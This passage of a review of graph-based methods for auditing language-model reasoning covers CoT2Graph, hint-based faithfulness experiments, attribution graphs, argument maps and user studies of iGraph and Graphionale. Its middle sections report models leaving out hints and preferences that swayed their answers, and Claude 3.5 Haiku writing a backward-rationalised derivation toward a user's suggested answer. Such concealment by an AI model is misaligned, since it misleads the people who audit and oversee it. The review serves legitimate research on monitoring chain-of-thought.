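| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 57.6% | 62.9% | 65.4% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 61.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% |

CoT2Graph was the most accurate for all three models, by about 2 points over LCoT2Tree and 3 to 8 points over length alone. Across 11 different splits of the first model's data into training and test sets, the standard deviation was 2.3 points for CoT2Graph and 2.8 for LCoT2Tree, about as large as the difference in their accuracy. Because CoT2Graph led for all three models, its advantage over LCoT2Tree is more likely to be real, but it is small.

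It is also unclear how much the loops contribute. A simpler network that averaged the features of the nodes and arrows, without passing information along the arrows, reached 68.4%. None of the reported variants left the repeated steps unmerged, which would have tested the loops' contribution directly.

The predictions can help choose between several answers. On 600 questions from MMLU-Pro, the first model was right in 43.2% of its traces. Using CoT2Graph to pick the most promising of five traces for each question raised accuracy to 54.5%, compared with 51.6% for the best method without a graph. Picking a correct trace whenever there was one would have given 68.3%.

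However, an auditor mainly needs to know which step is wrong, and the graphs were nearly useless for this. Banfi and colleagues trained a second network to classify individual steps, using labels from GPT-5 Mini. It recognised 65% of the relevant steps and 67% of the redundant ones, but only 7.0% of the partly hallucinated steps and 7.9% of the fully hallucinated ones.

One would expect this from a network that has no access to the text of the steps, because "4 × 12 = 46" and "4 × 12 = 48" can occupy the same position in a trace and have the same arrows. But redundancy is a relation between steps, so arrows can reveal it. Banfi and colleagues draw the same distinction and suggest combining the graph with methods that examine the content of a step.

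### What the highlighted steps explain

Banfi and colleagues also use GNNExplainer to identify the steps that mattered most for each prediction. It searches for a small part of the graph that is enough to preserve the prediction. When the network correctly predicted that an answer was right, the most important steps were usually in the first 20% to 25% of the trace, where the model planned its approach. When it correctly predicted that an answer was wrong, they were more often in the middle, at steps that combined many earlier ones.

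Banfi and colleagues state that these highlights explain the graph neural network, not the language model that wrote the trace. The highlights may therefore not mark where the reasoning succeeded or failed. The network may have learned that wrong answers often come with crowded steps in the middle, and it would then highlight such a step even if everything in it were correct. The researchers describe the pattern as an association and don't claim that these steps cause the errors.

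To test whether a highlighted step affected the answer, an auditor would have to change it and let the language model continue, as in the resampling experiments. The auditor would also have to read the step together with its premises to judge whether it is correct. The highlights could still help the auditor decide which steps to read first, but Banfi and colleagues have not tested this with people.

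## Steps the model does not write down

A graph built only from a trace can't show an influence that the model left out of the text, even one that decided the answer. Researchers study such omissions by putting a hint in the prompt, which gives them a known influence to look for in the trace.

### Hint experiments

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic popularized this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions from GPQA and MMLU. Young reports in *Lie to Me* (2026) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

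Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions.

1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong answer.
3. If its answer changes to the suggested one, the hint counts as having influenced it.
4. Another model reads the trace and judges whether it acknowledges relying on the hint.

Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the traces acknowledged them in 69.7% of the cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. It also depended on the hint:

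| What the hint tells the model | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question list this answer as the key | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

These rates vary widely with the method of judging. A second method counted any trace containing certain key phrases as an acknowledgement and sent only the rest to a panel of models. With this method, the rate of acknowledging the professor was 97.3% instead of 53.9%, probably because a trace can name the professor without admitting that the professor's opinion decided the answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, compared with 39% in the Anthropic one. Young's hints were more explicit, which may explain part of the difference. Both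 studies found many omissions, but the size of the problem is uncertain.

A newer test uses subtler cues and larger models. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. Each prompt revealed a preference, such as a political leaning, and asked for a position on a related question, such as a county's vote on resettling refugees. The preference appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, and either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails. The researchers then calculated

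unstated adoption = F × (1 − S)

where F is the share of answers that follow the preference and S is the share of those whose trace states the decision to do so. If half the answers follow the preference and 60% of their traces say so, unstated adoption is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%.

All 15 models stated the decision less often when the preference came from a tool, and also when they had to infer it from raw material. They adopted a preference without saying so 3 to 21 percentage points more often when it came from a tool result than when it came from a user message. Telling the models to attribute all relevant information to its source narrowed this gap in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models left out the decision more often for user messages. AI agents get much of their information through tools, so tests that put every hint in the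 user's message may make the agents' traces look more complete than they are.

### The missing arrow

Suppose a multiple-choice version of the baker's problem offers 28, 30, 48 and 66 as the number of rolls left. Without a hint, the model chooses 30. When the prompt adds that a professor believes the answer is 28, the model writes this invented trace:

1. 4 × 12 = 48 rolls.
2. Bakers usually keep two rolls for tasting, which leaves 46.
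3. 46 − 18 = 28, so the answer is 28.

An auditor who reads only this text would draw the main line of support as

question → step 1 → step 2 → step 3 → answer

The missing arrow is

hint → step 2

A premise checker might flag step 2, because the question doesn't mention tasting. That would locate the error but not explain why the model made it. If the hint had pointed to the right answer, or if the question had been a matter of opinion, there might have been no faulty step to flag.

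An auditor can test for the missing arrow by treating the hint as a node in AttriCoT, the deletion method from Wei and colleagues. Deleting the hint while keeping the trace would probably make step 2 much less likely. The probability of step 3 would change less, because the trace still contains the 46 that step 3 uses. The graph would therefore have a strong arrow from the hint to step 2 and a weaker one to step 3.

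The auditor can also run the model many times with and without the hint and compare the answers. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, use this comparison to calculate

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

where p₁ is the probability of the suggested answer with the hint and p₀ is its probability without it. If the model chooses 28 in 50% of runs with the hint and 10% without it, R is 0.8. At least 80% of the hinted runs that end in 28 then owe that answer to the hint, assuming that the hint doesn't make other routes to 28 more common. If only 30% of their traces acknowledge the hint, at least half of them omit an influence that mattered. But the comparison can't show which ones, because some of those runs would have ended in 28 anyway.

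Both tests require the auditor to suspect a particular part of the prompt. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a pipeline of counterfactual experiments that finds omitted influences without planted hints. It also finds traces that omit an important part of the model's decision but give no false reason for it.

### When the internals contradict the text

Lindsey and colleagues found two cases in which attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku contradict what the model wrote. In one, the model added 36 and 59. One path through its features estimated the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get about 92. A parallel path worked out the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, these paths gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9 to get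 15, carrying the 1, then adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

Every step of that explanation is correct, so a support graph of it would contain no error. The graph would show that 95 is the right sum, but not how the model found it. The explanation can't have helped produce the answer, because the model wrote it afterward. If the model had written the same steps first, it could have used the 15 and the carried 1, and the text might have matched the computation better.

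In the other case, the model had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. It can't calculate this cosine directly. The user said they had worked out the result by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. The attribution graph showed that the model had worked backwards to 0.8 from the user's answer, using the fact that the next step was to multiply by 5.

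| Source | Dependencies |
|---|---|
| The written text | cosine is 0.8 → 0.8 × 5 = 4 |
| The attribution graph | user's suggested 4 → cosine is 0.8 |

The text presents 0.8 as the reason for 4, but the model chose 0.8 because the user suggested 4. When the researchers changed the suggestion, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new number. On a similar problem with the square root of 0.64, which the model can calculate, it always reached the right answer whatever the user suggested. Changing the suggestion requires no access to the model's internals, so an outside auditor could run this part of the test.

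The attribution graph adds the route from the suggestion to the 0.8, but it doesn't show why the model attended to the suggestion, because the method doesn't trace what directs attention. The researchers also chose these prompts with a clear idea of what they might find.

Examining a model's internals doesn't always show how it reached an answer either. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied factual questions accompanied by hints from an authority. A monitor could distinguish changed answers from unchanged ones, but seven analyses of the models' internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. An auditor may therefore be able to establish that a hint affected an answer but not trace its path through the network.

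### Three kinds of unwritten step

The examples so far include omissions of different kinds, and each calls for a different graph.

| What the trace leaves out | Example | Graph that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A premise that any reader would supply | The 18 rolls sold came from the 4 trays | A support graph, where the written premises don't fully justify a step |
| A computation inside the network | How the model got 48 from 4 × 12 | An attribution graph |
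| An influence on the answer | The professor's opinion behind step 2 | An influence graph that includes the prompt, and sometimes an attribution graph |

An unstated premise is usually harmless, and writing out every one would make traces even longer. But a missing premise is a problem when it is false or the reader can't guess it. One user whom Chen and colleagues surveyed for ReasonDiag complained of abrupt jumps between steps. A support graph can mark such a gap if the checker notices it.

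Every trace also leaves out most of the computation, and an auditor can rarely object to that. Bürger and colleagues point out that a trace with every detail would be a transcript of the whole computation, so they ask only that a trace mention the key factors behind the answer. By that standard, the model should mention the professor but needn't explain how it multiplied 4 by 12.

### Tasks too hard to do without writing

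Most hints are easy to use. A model can read "the answer is A" and choose A without writing anything about the hint. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is why models leave hints out of their traces. In this account, the model already has an answer and writes a justification afterwards. Its trace should be much more informative when it can't reach the answer without writing.

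METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) provides the strongest evidence for this view. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B mathematics problems they had failed in all ten attempts. Each prompt contained one of 131 types of clue to the answer. Some clues gave the answer outright, while others hid it in a calculation or a puzzle inside an email.

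METR measured how often each model could solve a clue without writing out its reasoning. In 21,272 traces, the clue was too hard for the model to use that way. Only three of those traces plausibly omitted both the main steps of solving the clue and any mention of it.

This result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. Suppose the clue gives the answer as 7 + 8 × 2. The model writes that it dreamed it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 to get 23. METR counts this trace as faithful in the relaxed sense because it shows the calculation. A support graph would contain the nodes for 16 and 23, but they would lead back to a dream instead of the clue. Under a stricter definition, which requires the trace to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on hard clues.

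The traces were still useful for detection. OpenAI's o3 was given each problem and trace but not the clue, and it correctly identified 99.3% of the traces that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. However, the researchers had used an unusual prompt to make the models follow the clues, which they otherwise often ignored, and this prompt may have made the models mention clues more often.

Bürger and colleagues reply that a trace can be necessary for the answer and still omit an influence on it. They gave the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B patient records with 22 attributes and asked it to choose among ten thyroid conditions. They studied cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without a trace, so the trace can't simply have justified an answer the model already had. In these cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers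 and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%, but the traces almost never mentioned either influence.

The patient's sex and the thyroxine entry influenced the answer mostly through the reasoning as the model wrote it, even though the text didn't mention them. To test whether the model used each attribute only when answering, the researchers took traces written without the attribute and stopped each where the model had settled on an answer. They then added the attribute to the prompt while keeping the internal state of the trace fixed. The direct effect on the answer was about 7% of the total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. In a graph, the missing arrows would therefore mostly lead from the attribute to steps of the trace, not straight to the diagnosis.

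The two results are compatible. METR's hard clues took several steps to work out, and those steps showed up in the text, whereas a patient's sex can slightly influence many steps without needing a step of its own. Bürger and colleagues suggest that an influence becomes visible when the model must devote enough consecutive tokens to it, but they haven't tested this. Their experiments cover only harmless tasks and models of up to 31 billion parameters.

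*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* notes that even when a model needs its trace to reach an answer, someone monitoring that trace may be reading a wrong derivation.

### Summaries and hidden traces

Outsiders often can't read the trace at all. Chen and colleagues recorded what seven providers showed in March 2026:

| Provider and example model | Through the API | In the product |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Summary | Summary |
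| Google, Gemini 3 | Summary | Summary |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Full trace | Summary |
| xAI, Grok 3 and 4 | Nothing | Summary |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-R1 | Full trace | Full trace |
| Qwen, Qwen3 and 3.5 | Full trace | Full trace |
| Mistral, Magistral | Full trace | Full trace |

Anthropic's newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Fable 5, also give outsiders only a summary.

ReasonDiag can still draw a less detailed graph from a summary with dozens of steps, but one node may stand for many steps of the original trace, and a revision may disappear. If the summary doesn't mention a hint, the auditor can't tell whether the original trace did.

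An auditor who sees only the final answer misses even more. In a rough keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Without the full trace and the model's weights, an auditor cannot delete steps one at a time or compute attribution graphs. The auditor can still remove a suspected influence, such as a hint, from the prompt, run the model repeatedly and compare the answers. This could establish an arrow from the hint to the answer, but it would not reveal the steps in between.

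## Argument maps tested on 204 people

An auditor who can't see a model's trace can still ask a model to set out the case for an answer. An argument map shows that case as a diagram, with arrows joining claims to the conclusions they support or oppose. Researchers use these maps to calculate a model's answer or to explain one it has already given. A 2026 study with 204 participants compared explanatory maps with text. The maps helped people catch wrong answers to verbal puzzles but led to worse decisions on visual ones.

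### What an argument map contains

Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, use these conventions:

- A **reason** is a group of claims that support a conclusion together. If one of them fails, the whole reason fails.
- Claims that support the conclusion independently form separate reasons.
- An **objection** is a claim, or a group of claims, that lowers confidence in a conclusion.
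- A dashed border marks a premise that the argument needs but the text leaves out.

For the claim that the baker has 30 rolls left, "4 × 12 = 48" and "the baker sold 18" form one reason, because the subtraction needs both. "Someone counted 30 rolls on the shelf" would be a separate reason, and it would still support the claim if the multiplication were wrong. The assumption that the 18 rolls came from the 4 trays would get a dashed border. The premise graphs of Mukherjee and colleagues have no node for such an assumption.

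Argument maps date back to nineteenth-century logic teaching. In the early twentieth century, the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore charted trial evidence, using shapes for facts and claims and lines for the reasoning between them. Lawyers had almost forgotten these charts by the 1960s, but later scholars revived them. Maps became popular in teaching only when software made them easy to redraw. Early programs included Reason!Able, from the University of Melbourne, and Araucaria, which Chris Reed and Glenn Rowe developed at the University of Dundee in 2001.

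### Evidence from university courses

The main evidence that mapping improves reasoning comes from teaching. In *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (2015), van Gelder pooled 26 studies that tested students before and after a one-semester course based on argument maps. Scores rose by about 0.7 standard deviations on average, and by 0.85 in the 15 most intensive courses. Van Gelder cites a gain of about 0.11 from a semester at university without such a course, and 0.34 from critical-thinking teaching in general. TUM Clearinghouse (2023) summarises a later meta-analysis that estimates this last gain at 0.30.

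These comparisons are rough because the gains come from separate studies with different students and tests. No one had run a large randomised trial by then. Many of the 26 studies were unpublished, and van Gelder had helped develop the method.

Cullen and colleagues added a control group. Between 2013 and 2017, 105 Princeton students took a 12-week seminar in which they mapped arguments from philosophy papers. The control group was another 56 first-year students who did not take the seminar, though many had wanted a place. Both groups answered reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, at the start and end of the semester. The seminar students improved by 2.6 questions and the control group by 0.5, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations. A grader who didn't know which group had written each essay also gave the seminar students higher marks.

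But the seminar involved far more than diagrams. Its students spent about 5.5 hours a week on problem sets and received detailed feedback, while the control students had no training in analysing arguments. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the design can't separate the effect of the diagrams from that of the teaching.

The wider literature has similar weaknesses. *Charting the field* (2025) reviews 45 studies of argument visualisation, of which 34 were quasi-experimental and 26 had fewer than 50 participants. *The Effectiveness of Instruction in Critical Thinking* reports that most of the largest improvements came from courses on computer-assisted mapping, but it also cites two meta-analyses that favour teaching critical thinking as part of another subject.

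Students in these courses mostly learned by drawing maps themselves. An auditor would usually read a map that a program had drawn, and the benefit of drawing may not carry over to reading.

### Maps that determine the answer

Researchers usually draw a reasoning graph after the model has answered, so the graph may misrepresent how the answer arose. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that avoids this problem by calculating the answer from the graph. The method classifies claims such as "Kepler's works were once banned in Spain" as true or false.

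1. A language model writes one argument for the claim and one against it. In a deeper version, it also writes an argument for and against each of these, which gives seven nodes in total.
2. The model scores each argument from 0 to 1 for how convincing it is. The claim itself starts with either a neutral 0.5 or the model's own confidence in it.
3. A fixed formula combines the scores, working up from the outermost arguments to the claim.
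4. The claim counts as true if its final strength is above 0.5.

The formula, called DF-QuAD, first combines all the supporters of a claim. If their strengths are s₁ to sₙ, the combined support is

S = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₙ)

The combined attack, A, follows the same rule. With a starting score b, the final strength is

b + (1 − b) × (S − A) if S is at least A

b − b × (A − S) if A is larger

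In the Kepler example, the supporting argument scores 0.85 and the attacking one 0.70. If the claim starts at 0.70, its final strength is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.15, or 0.745, close to the 0.75 that Freedman and colleagues give. The method therefore labels the claim true. If a user finds the supporting argument weak and lowers its score to 0.20, the attack becomes stronger than the support. The claim's strength then falls to 0.70 − 0.70 × 0.50, or 0.35, and the label changes to false.

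An arrow in this graph is part of a calculation, so its effect on the answer is known exactly. Freedman and colleagues prove that raising the score of an argument that supports the claim, or of one that attacks an attacker, can never lower the claim's strength. The graph therefore faithfully shows how the formula produced the answer, but not why the model wrote these arguments or gave them these scores.

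The accuracy results show how much this gap matters. Each dataset contained 500 claims, half of them true. "Confidence alone" means the model scored the claim without writing any arguments. The last two columns use one argument for the claim and one against it.

| Model and claims | Chain of thought | Confidence alone | Arguments, neutral start | Arguments, model's own start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
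| GPT-4o mini, common misconceptions | 79% | 79% | 74% | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini, multi-step questions | 75% | 74% | 66% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini, medicine | 72% | 71% | 62% | 71% |
| GPT-4o, medicine | 85% | 82% | 74% | 83% |

When the claim's starting score was the model's own confidence, the method was about as accurate as an ordinary chain of thought and hardly more accurate than that confidence alone. When only the arguments determined the result, accuracy was 7 to 9 points lower. Much of the accuracy therefore seems to come from that starting score, which the graph uses but doesn't explain.

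The formula also suits some claims better than others, because it treats supporting claims as independent. Suppose "4 × 12 = 48" supports the baker's answer with a strength of 0.9. If an auditor finds that "the baker sold 18" is false and sets its strength to 0, the combined support is still 0.9, even though the subtraction no longer works. Under the conventions of Cullen and colleagues, the two claims would form a single reason, which would fail. Freedman and colleagues have in mind claims that have points for and against but don't break down into steps, such as whether drinking milk with a cough is a good idea.

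Several later projects build on this method. *MArgE* (2025) extends it to arguments from several models. In *ArgLLM-App*, Dejl, Gorur and Toni (2026) present a web tool that recalculates the answer when users change a score with a slider or add an argument. They limit the maps it generates to two layers of arguments to avoid overloading users, but report no user tests.

In these versions, a correction affects only the current case. In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) instead use clinical guidelines to build a general map for each treatment of an aggressive brain tumour. Each argument has a condition, and a program keeps only the arguments whose conditions fit the patient. If a doctor corrects an argument in the shared map, the correction, right or wrong, also applies to later patients who meet that argument's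 condition.

### How Graphionale makes its maps

Graphionale (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses argument maps to explain an answer, not to calculate it. The researchers first showed a rough version to ten people, who complained of crowded diagrams and boxes full of text. The final version shortens each claim to a few words and shows the full sentence when the user points at it. Colours and line styles distinguish support from objection, and users can fold away branches they don't need.

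GPT-5.4 takes a question and an answer and maps an argument that ends in that answer. Suppose a puzzle asks when Mia could have visited the park between 5 and 8 in the morning. Witnesses saw her out walking from 5 to 6 and at work from 7 to 8, so the answer is 6 to 7. In the map, "Mia was at work from 7 to 8" is an objection to "she went from 7 to 8", which is itself an objection to the conclusion. An objection to a rival answer therefore supports the conclusion.

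To argue for "7 to 8" instead, the model would have to omit the sighting at work or misstate it. The reader could check a misstated sighting in its box on the map, but would notice an omitted one only by comparing the map with the question.

The model then turns the same map into text with headings and bullet points, so both formats contain the same claims. This makes the comparison fairer than one between a map and an unrelated explanation.

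### The experiment

Wang and colleagues recruited US adults online, and 204 of them passed the attention checks. About 9% had professional or research experience with AI. Each participant used one format on one kind of puzzle:

| | Map | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal puzzles | 57 people | 50 people |
| Visual puzzles | 51 people | 46 people |

In the verbal puzzles, participants had to work out when something could have happened, the order of seven objects, or who held which object after a series of swaps. The visual puzzles were grids of shapes with one panel missing, and participants had to choose the panel that completed the pattern.

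After a tutorial, everyone worked through 15 puzzles, 5 easy and 10 hard. For each one, they gave an answer, read the AI's explanation and then gave a final answer. The explanation argued for a wrong answer in 5 of the puzzles, 1 easy and 4 hard.

The next table shows the difference between the map and text groups in percentage points. A positive number means the behaviour was more common with maps. The approximate values follow from Wang and colleagues' regression coefficients, and the study doesn't list them as significant.

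| | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Over-trust: followed a wrong AI answer | −14.4 | about +11 |
| Error correction: replaced a wrong AI answer with the right one | +12.7 | −23.3 |
| Under-trust: rejected a correct AI answer | about +3 | +18.6 |
| Appropriate trust: accepted correct answers and rejected wrong ones | about +3 | −16.5 |

On verbal puzzles, the maps helped people follow fewer wrong AI answers (over-trust) and correct more of them (error correction). The evidence for this is moderate. If maps made no difference, results at least this large would occur by chance in about one in 30 experiments for over-trust and one in 25 for error correction. The evidence is stronger for hard verbal puzzles, where over-trust fell by 19.9 percentage points and error correction rose by 18.2. On the four hard puzzles with a wrong AI answer, people using a map followed 0.8 fewer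 wrong answers on average and corrected 0.7 more.

Wang and colleagues found no such benefit on easy verbal puzzles. But each person saw only one easy puzzle with a wrong AI answer, so the experiment could have missed an effect.

On visual puzzles, the maps hurt people's performance at both levels of difficulty. People using them corrected fewer wrong answers and rejected more correct ones.

### Ratings and results point in opposite directions

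The participants' opinions didn't match their results. On verbal puzzles, where maps helped, people who used them rated satisfaction 0.76 points lower and ease of use 0.72 points lower on seven-point scales than people who read text. They also found the task more demanding. On visual puzzles, where maps made results worse, map users rated satisfaction 0.74 points higher and helpfulness 0.68 points higher, although they again reported more effort.

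In both cases, the format with better ratings led to worse decisions. No one used both formats, so the ratings come from different people rather than from one person comparing the two. Even so, the result suggests that designing an auditing tool around what users say they like could lead to worse decisions.

Participants' comments suggest that the low ratings on verbal puzzles may be partly due to the maps exposing the AI's mistakes, which made them unpleasant to use. About 23% of those who used maps on verbal puzzles linked their confidence in the display to whether the AI's reasoning was right, compared with 6% on visual puzzles. One wrote, "Once it gets one thing wrong it's hard to follow the logic."

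### Why the effect reversed

Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to how well the map fits the puzzle. In a verbal puzzle, each box can contain one inference, which the reader can check against the question. A visual puzzle requires comparing shapes across a grid. The map turns these comparisons into statements separate from the picture, so the reader has to keep the picture in mind while reading the map. Several participants asked for colours or highlights on the images themselves.

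This account is plausible but can't be complete, because the text contained the same statements as the map and its readers also had to connect words with pictures. More than a quarter of those who commented on the text asked for visual overlays too. The map differed from the text in its arrangement, its shortened boxes and the option to fold branches away. People who relied on the short labels may have missed details given in the text. Consistent with this, people using maps spent an average of 28.2 seconds on each visual puzzle trial, compared with 36.7 seconds for people reading text, though times on verbal puzzles didn't differ reliably. Wang and colleagues changed all these features together, so the experiment can't show which of them caused the harm.

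They also suggest that the maps gave people a false sense of understanding on visual puzzles and made flawed reasoning look more credible. That would explain why people spent less time but gave higher ratings, but not why under-trust rose, since people who found the AI more credible should have rejected fewer of its correct answers. The maps seem to have made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is a different problem from trusting the AI too much.

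The study also compared verbal and visual reasoning using only one collection of verbal puzzles and one of visual puzzles. Wang and colleagues limit their conclusion to argument maps and leave open whether another kind of diagram, such as one drawn over the images, would help with visual tasks.

### People who like to think hard

Before the puzzles, participants rated four statements, such as "Thinking is not my idea of fun." Psychologists use such statements to measure need for cognition, a person's tendency to seek out and enjoy demanding thought.

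The higher people scored on this scale, the more the maps reduced their over-trust and increased their under-trust. Their scores were not reliably linked to the maps' effect on error correction or appropriate trust. The maps may therefore have made keen thinkers more sceptical of the AI in general, without making them better at telling when it was wrong.

Wang and colleagues also divided the participants into high-scoring and low-scoring halves. On verbal puzzles, maps reduced over-trust by 19.5 points in the high-scoring half and had no reliable effect in the low-scoring half. Error correction in the high-scoring half rose by 15.2 points, just short of statistical significance. They conclude that a map helps only people who are willing to work through it. The over-trust result supports this, but the evidence that maps also help keen thinkers correct more errors is weak.

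### From puzzles to audits

The maps in this study represent justifications that GPT-5.4 wrote for answers it was given, so each answer shaped every step of its justification, but the map has no arrow to show this. Claude 3.5 Haiku did something similar when it worked backwards from a user's suggested answer to a value for the cosine of 23,423. The experiment therefore tests whether people can check a written argument, not whether a map reveals how a model reached its answer.

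The errors may also differ from those in real traces. Before the experiment, two coders examined 60 maps supporting wrong answers. Half contained a faulty inference, 43% contained false or invented evidence, and 17% left out an important constraint. A model that has to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer must make a mistake somewhere, and that mistake may be more obvious than one it makes while trying to solve the puzzle. In tests by Mukherjee and colleagues, language models also recognised inserted errors more easily than naturally occurring ones.

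The maps were also much tidier than a trace. GPT-5.4 was instructed to use as few nodes as possible, so the maps contained no corrections, repeated checks or abandoned attempts. Even then, 17.5% of the people who used maps on verbal puzzles complained about the branching. A map of a 144-sentence trace could be far harder to follow, but plain text would be harder too, so either format could turn out better for long traces.

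Few participants resembled professional auditors. The participants had a short tutorial, while Cullen and colleagues gave their students 12 weeks of practice. Trained auditors might benefit more from maps, or they might read text well enough to need maps less. The AI's answers were also wrong one time in three. If an AI were wrong only once in 50 answers, rejecting slightly more of the correct answers could outweigh the benefit of catching more errors.

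The puzzles were short, and each had a single right answer that people could work out without help. A participant could therefore correct an error by solving the puzzle again, without finding the faulty step. Wang and colleagues scored only the final answer, so their results support using maps to reduce over-trust on verbal problems but don't show whether maps help people locate errors. The user studies of ReasonDiag and of iGraph, another interactive graph, test more directly whether people can find errors in the reasoning.

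## iGraph and ReasonDiag, interactive graphs for finding errors

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 students to do what an auditor does, which is to decide whether a solution contains an error and find the faulty step. The students saw solutions as plain text, interactive text, code or a graph called iGraph, and the graph group found the most errors. ReasonDiag, which Chen and colleagues designed after surveying experienced users, also marks steps as suspected errors.

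### Four ways to show a solution

One of the problems asks for the area, in square feet, of a bathroom with 10 six-inch tiles along its width and 20 along its length. A graph of the solution would have nodes for the numbers in the question, the width of 5 feet, the length of 10 feet, and the area of 50 square feet. The arrows represent the operations that turn one value into the next. They are support links, because a language model derives them from the text of the solution. If the solution wrongly converted 60 inches into 6 feet, the reader could follow the arrows from that width to the wrong area.

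The interactive text shows one written step at a time. The code format turns the steps into lines of pseudo-code that the user can play through like a program.

All three interactive formats also have features that the plain text lacks. The question stays visible in a panel on the left, above a summary of its key numbers. Each variable keeps the same colour throughout, and buttons let the user move forwards and backwards. iGraph also has text under the diagram.

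### Planted errors and results

Zhou and colleagues used GSM8K solutions from an existing dataset with nine types of planted error, including wrong calculations, missing steps, invented facts and faulty unit conversions. Each solution had four to seven steps, with the wrong one labeled. To keep the reasoning the same across all four formats, Claude 3.7 Sonnet converted every solution into a common set of tags, from which a language model generated each format.

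The researchers recruited 129 students at two US universities and excluded four whose times were unusually short or long. Each student used one format to check ten solutions. One solution was correct, and the other nine covered the nine error types, with one error in each. If students judged a solution wrong, they also had to name the faulty step.

| Format | Right-or-wrong judgements correct | Faulty step located | Average time per solution |
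|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

Every interactive format beat plain text on both accuracy measures after correction for multiple comparisons. For right-or-wrong judgements, the evidence of an improvement was strongest for the graph (p = 0.003), while the improvement with interactive text was only just significant (p = 0.047). The three interactive formats did not differ significantly from one another in these judgements, and no two formats differed significantly in time. Zhou and colleagues also report an identical overall test result for judgements, localization and time. Three different datasets would almost never produce this, so at least two of the results are probably copying mistakes.

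The scores in the first column are hard to interpret because nine in ten solutions were wrong. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, higher than any group. A format could therefore raise the score just by making students more suspicious. Each student also saw only one correct solution, which is too few to measure false alarms well.

Locating the faulty step is better evidence, because a guess among four to seven steps would be right only 14% to 25% of the time. The graph group located it 19 percentage points more often than the plain-text group.

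The task was still much easier than auditing a long trace. All the students had taken mathematics beyond high school, so they could have found many errors by solving these short school problems themselves.

### How much the graph adds

Interactive text, which has no arrows, achieved most of the graph's improvement over plain text. It raised the score for right-or-wrong judgements by 7.1 points and the graph added another 5.0, so interactive text achieved 59% of the total gain. For localization, interactive text added 13.2 points and the graph another 5.9, which puts interactive text's share at 69%.

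The remaining five or six points are the best available estimate of what the graph adds. For the judgements, a difference of this size could be due to chance, but with about 31 students per format, the experiment could also have missed a real benefit. iGraph also includes text, so the comparison tests a graph with text rather than a graph alone.

It is also unclear which of the shared features helped. The code format, which didn't hide the later steps, did about as well as interactive text, so showing one step at a time may not be essential. Among students who used the graphs, 97% were neutral or positive about the step-by-step display, compared with 57% of those who used the code format, but these ratings don't show whether the display helped anyone find more errors.

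*HoT* (2025) tested coloured highlights without a graph. People checked answers about 15 seconds faster with highlights, but they were also more likely to believe an answer was right. That tendency would have lowered scores in the iGraph experiment, where most solutions were wrong. Colour alone therefore probably doesn't explain iGraph's higher accuracy, although it may have saved some time.

A stricter experiment would change one feature at a time, for example by comparing a static graph with static text that has the same colours, summary and layout.

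### ReTrace and layouts without arrows

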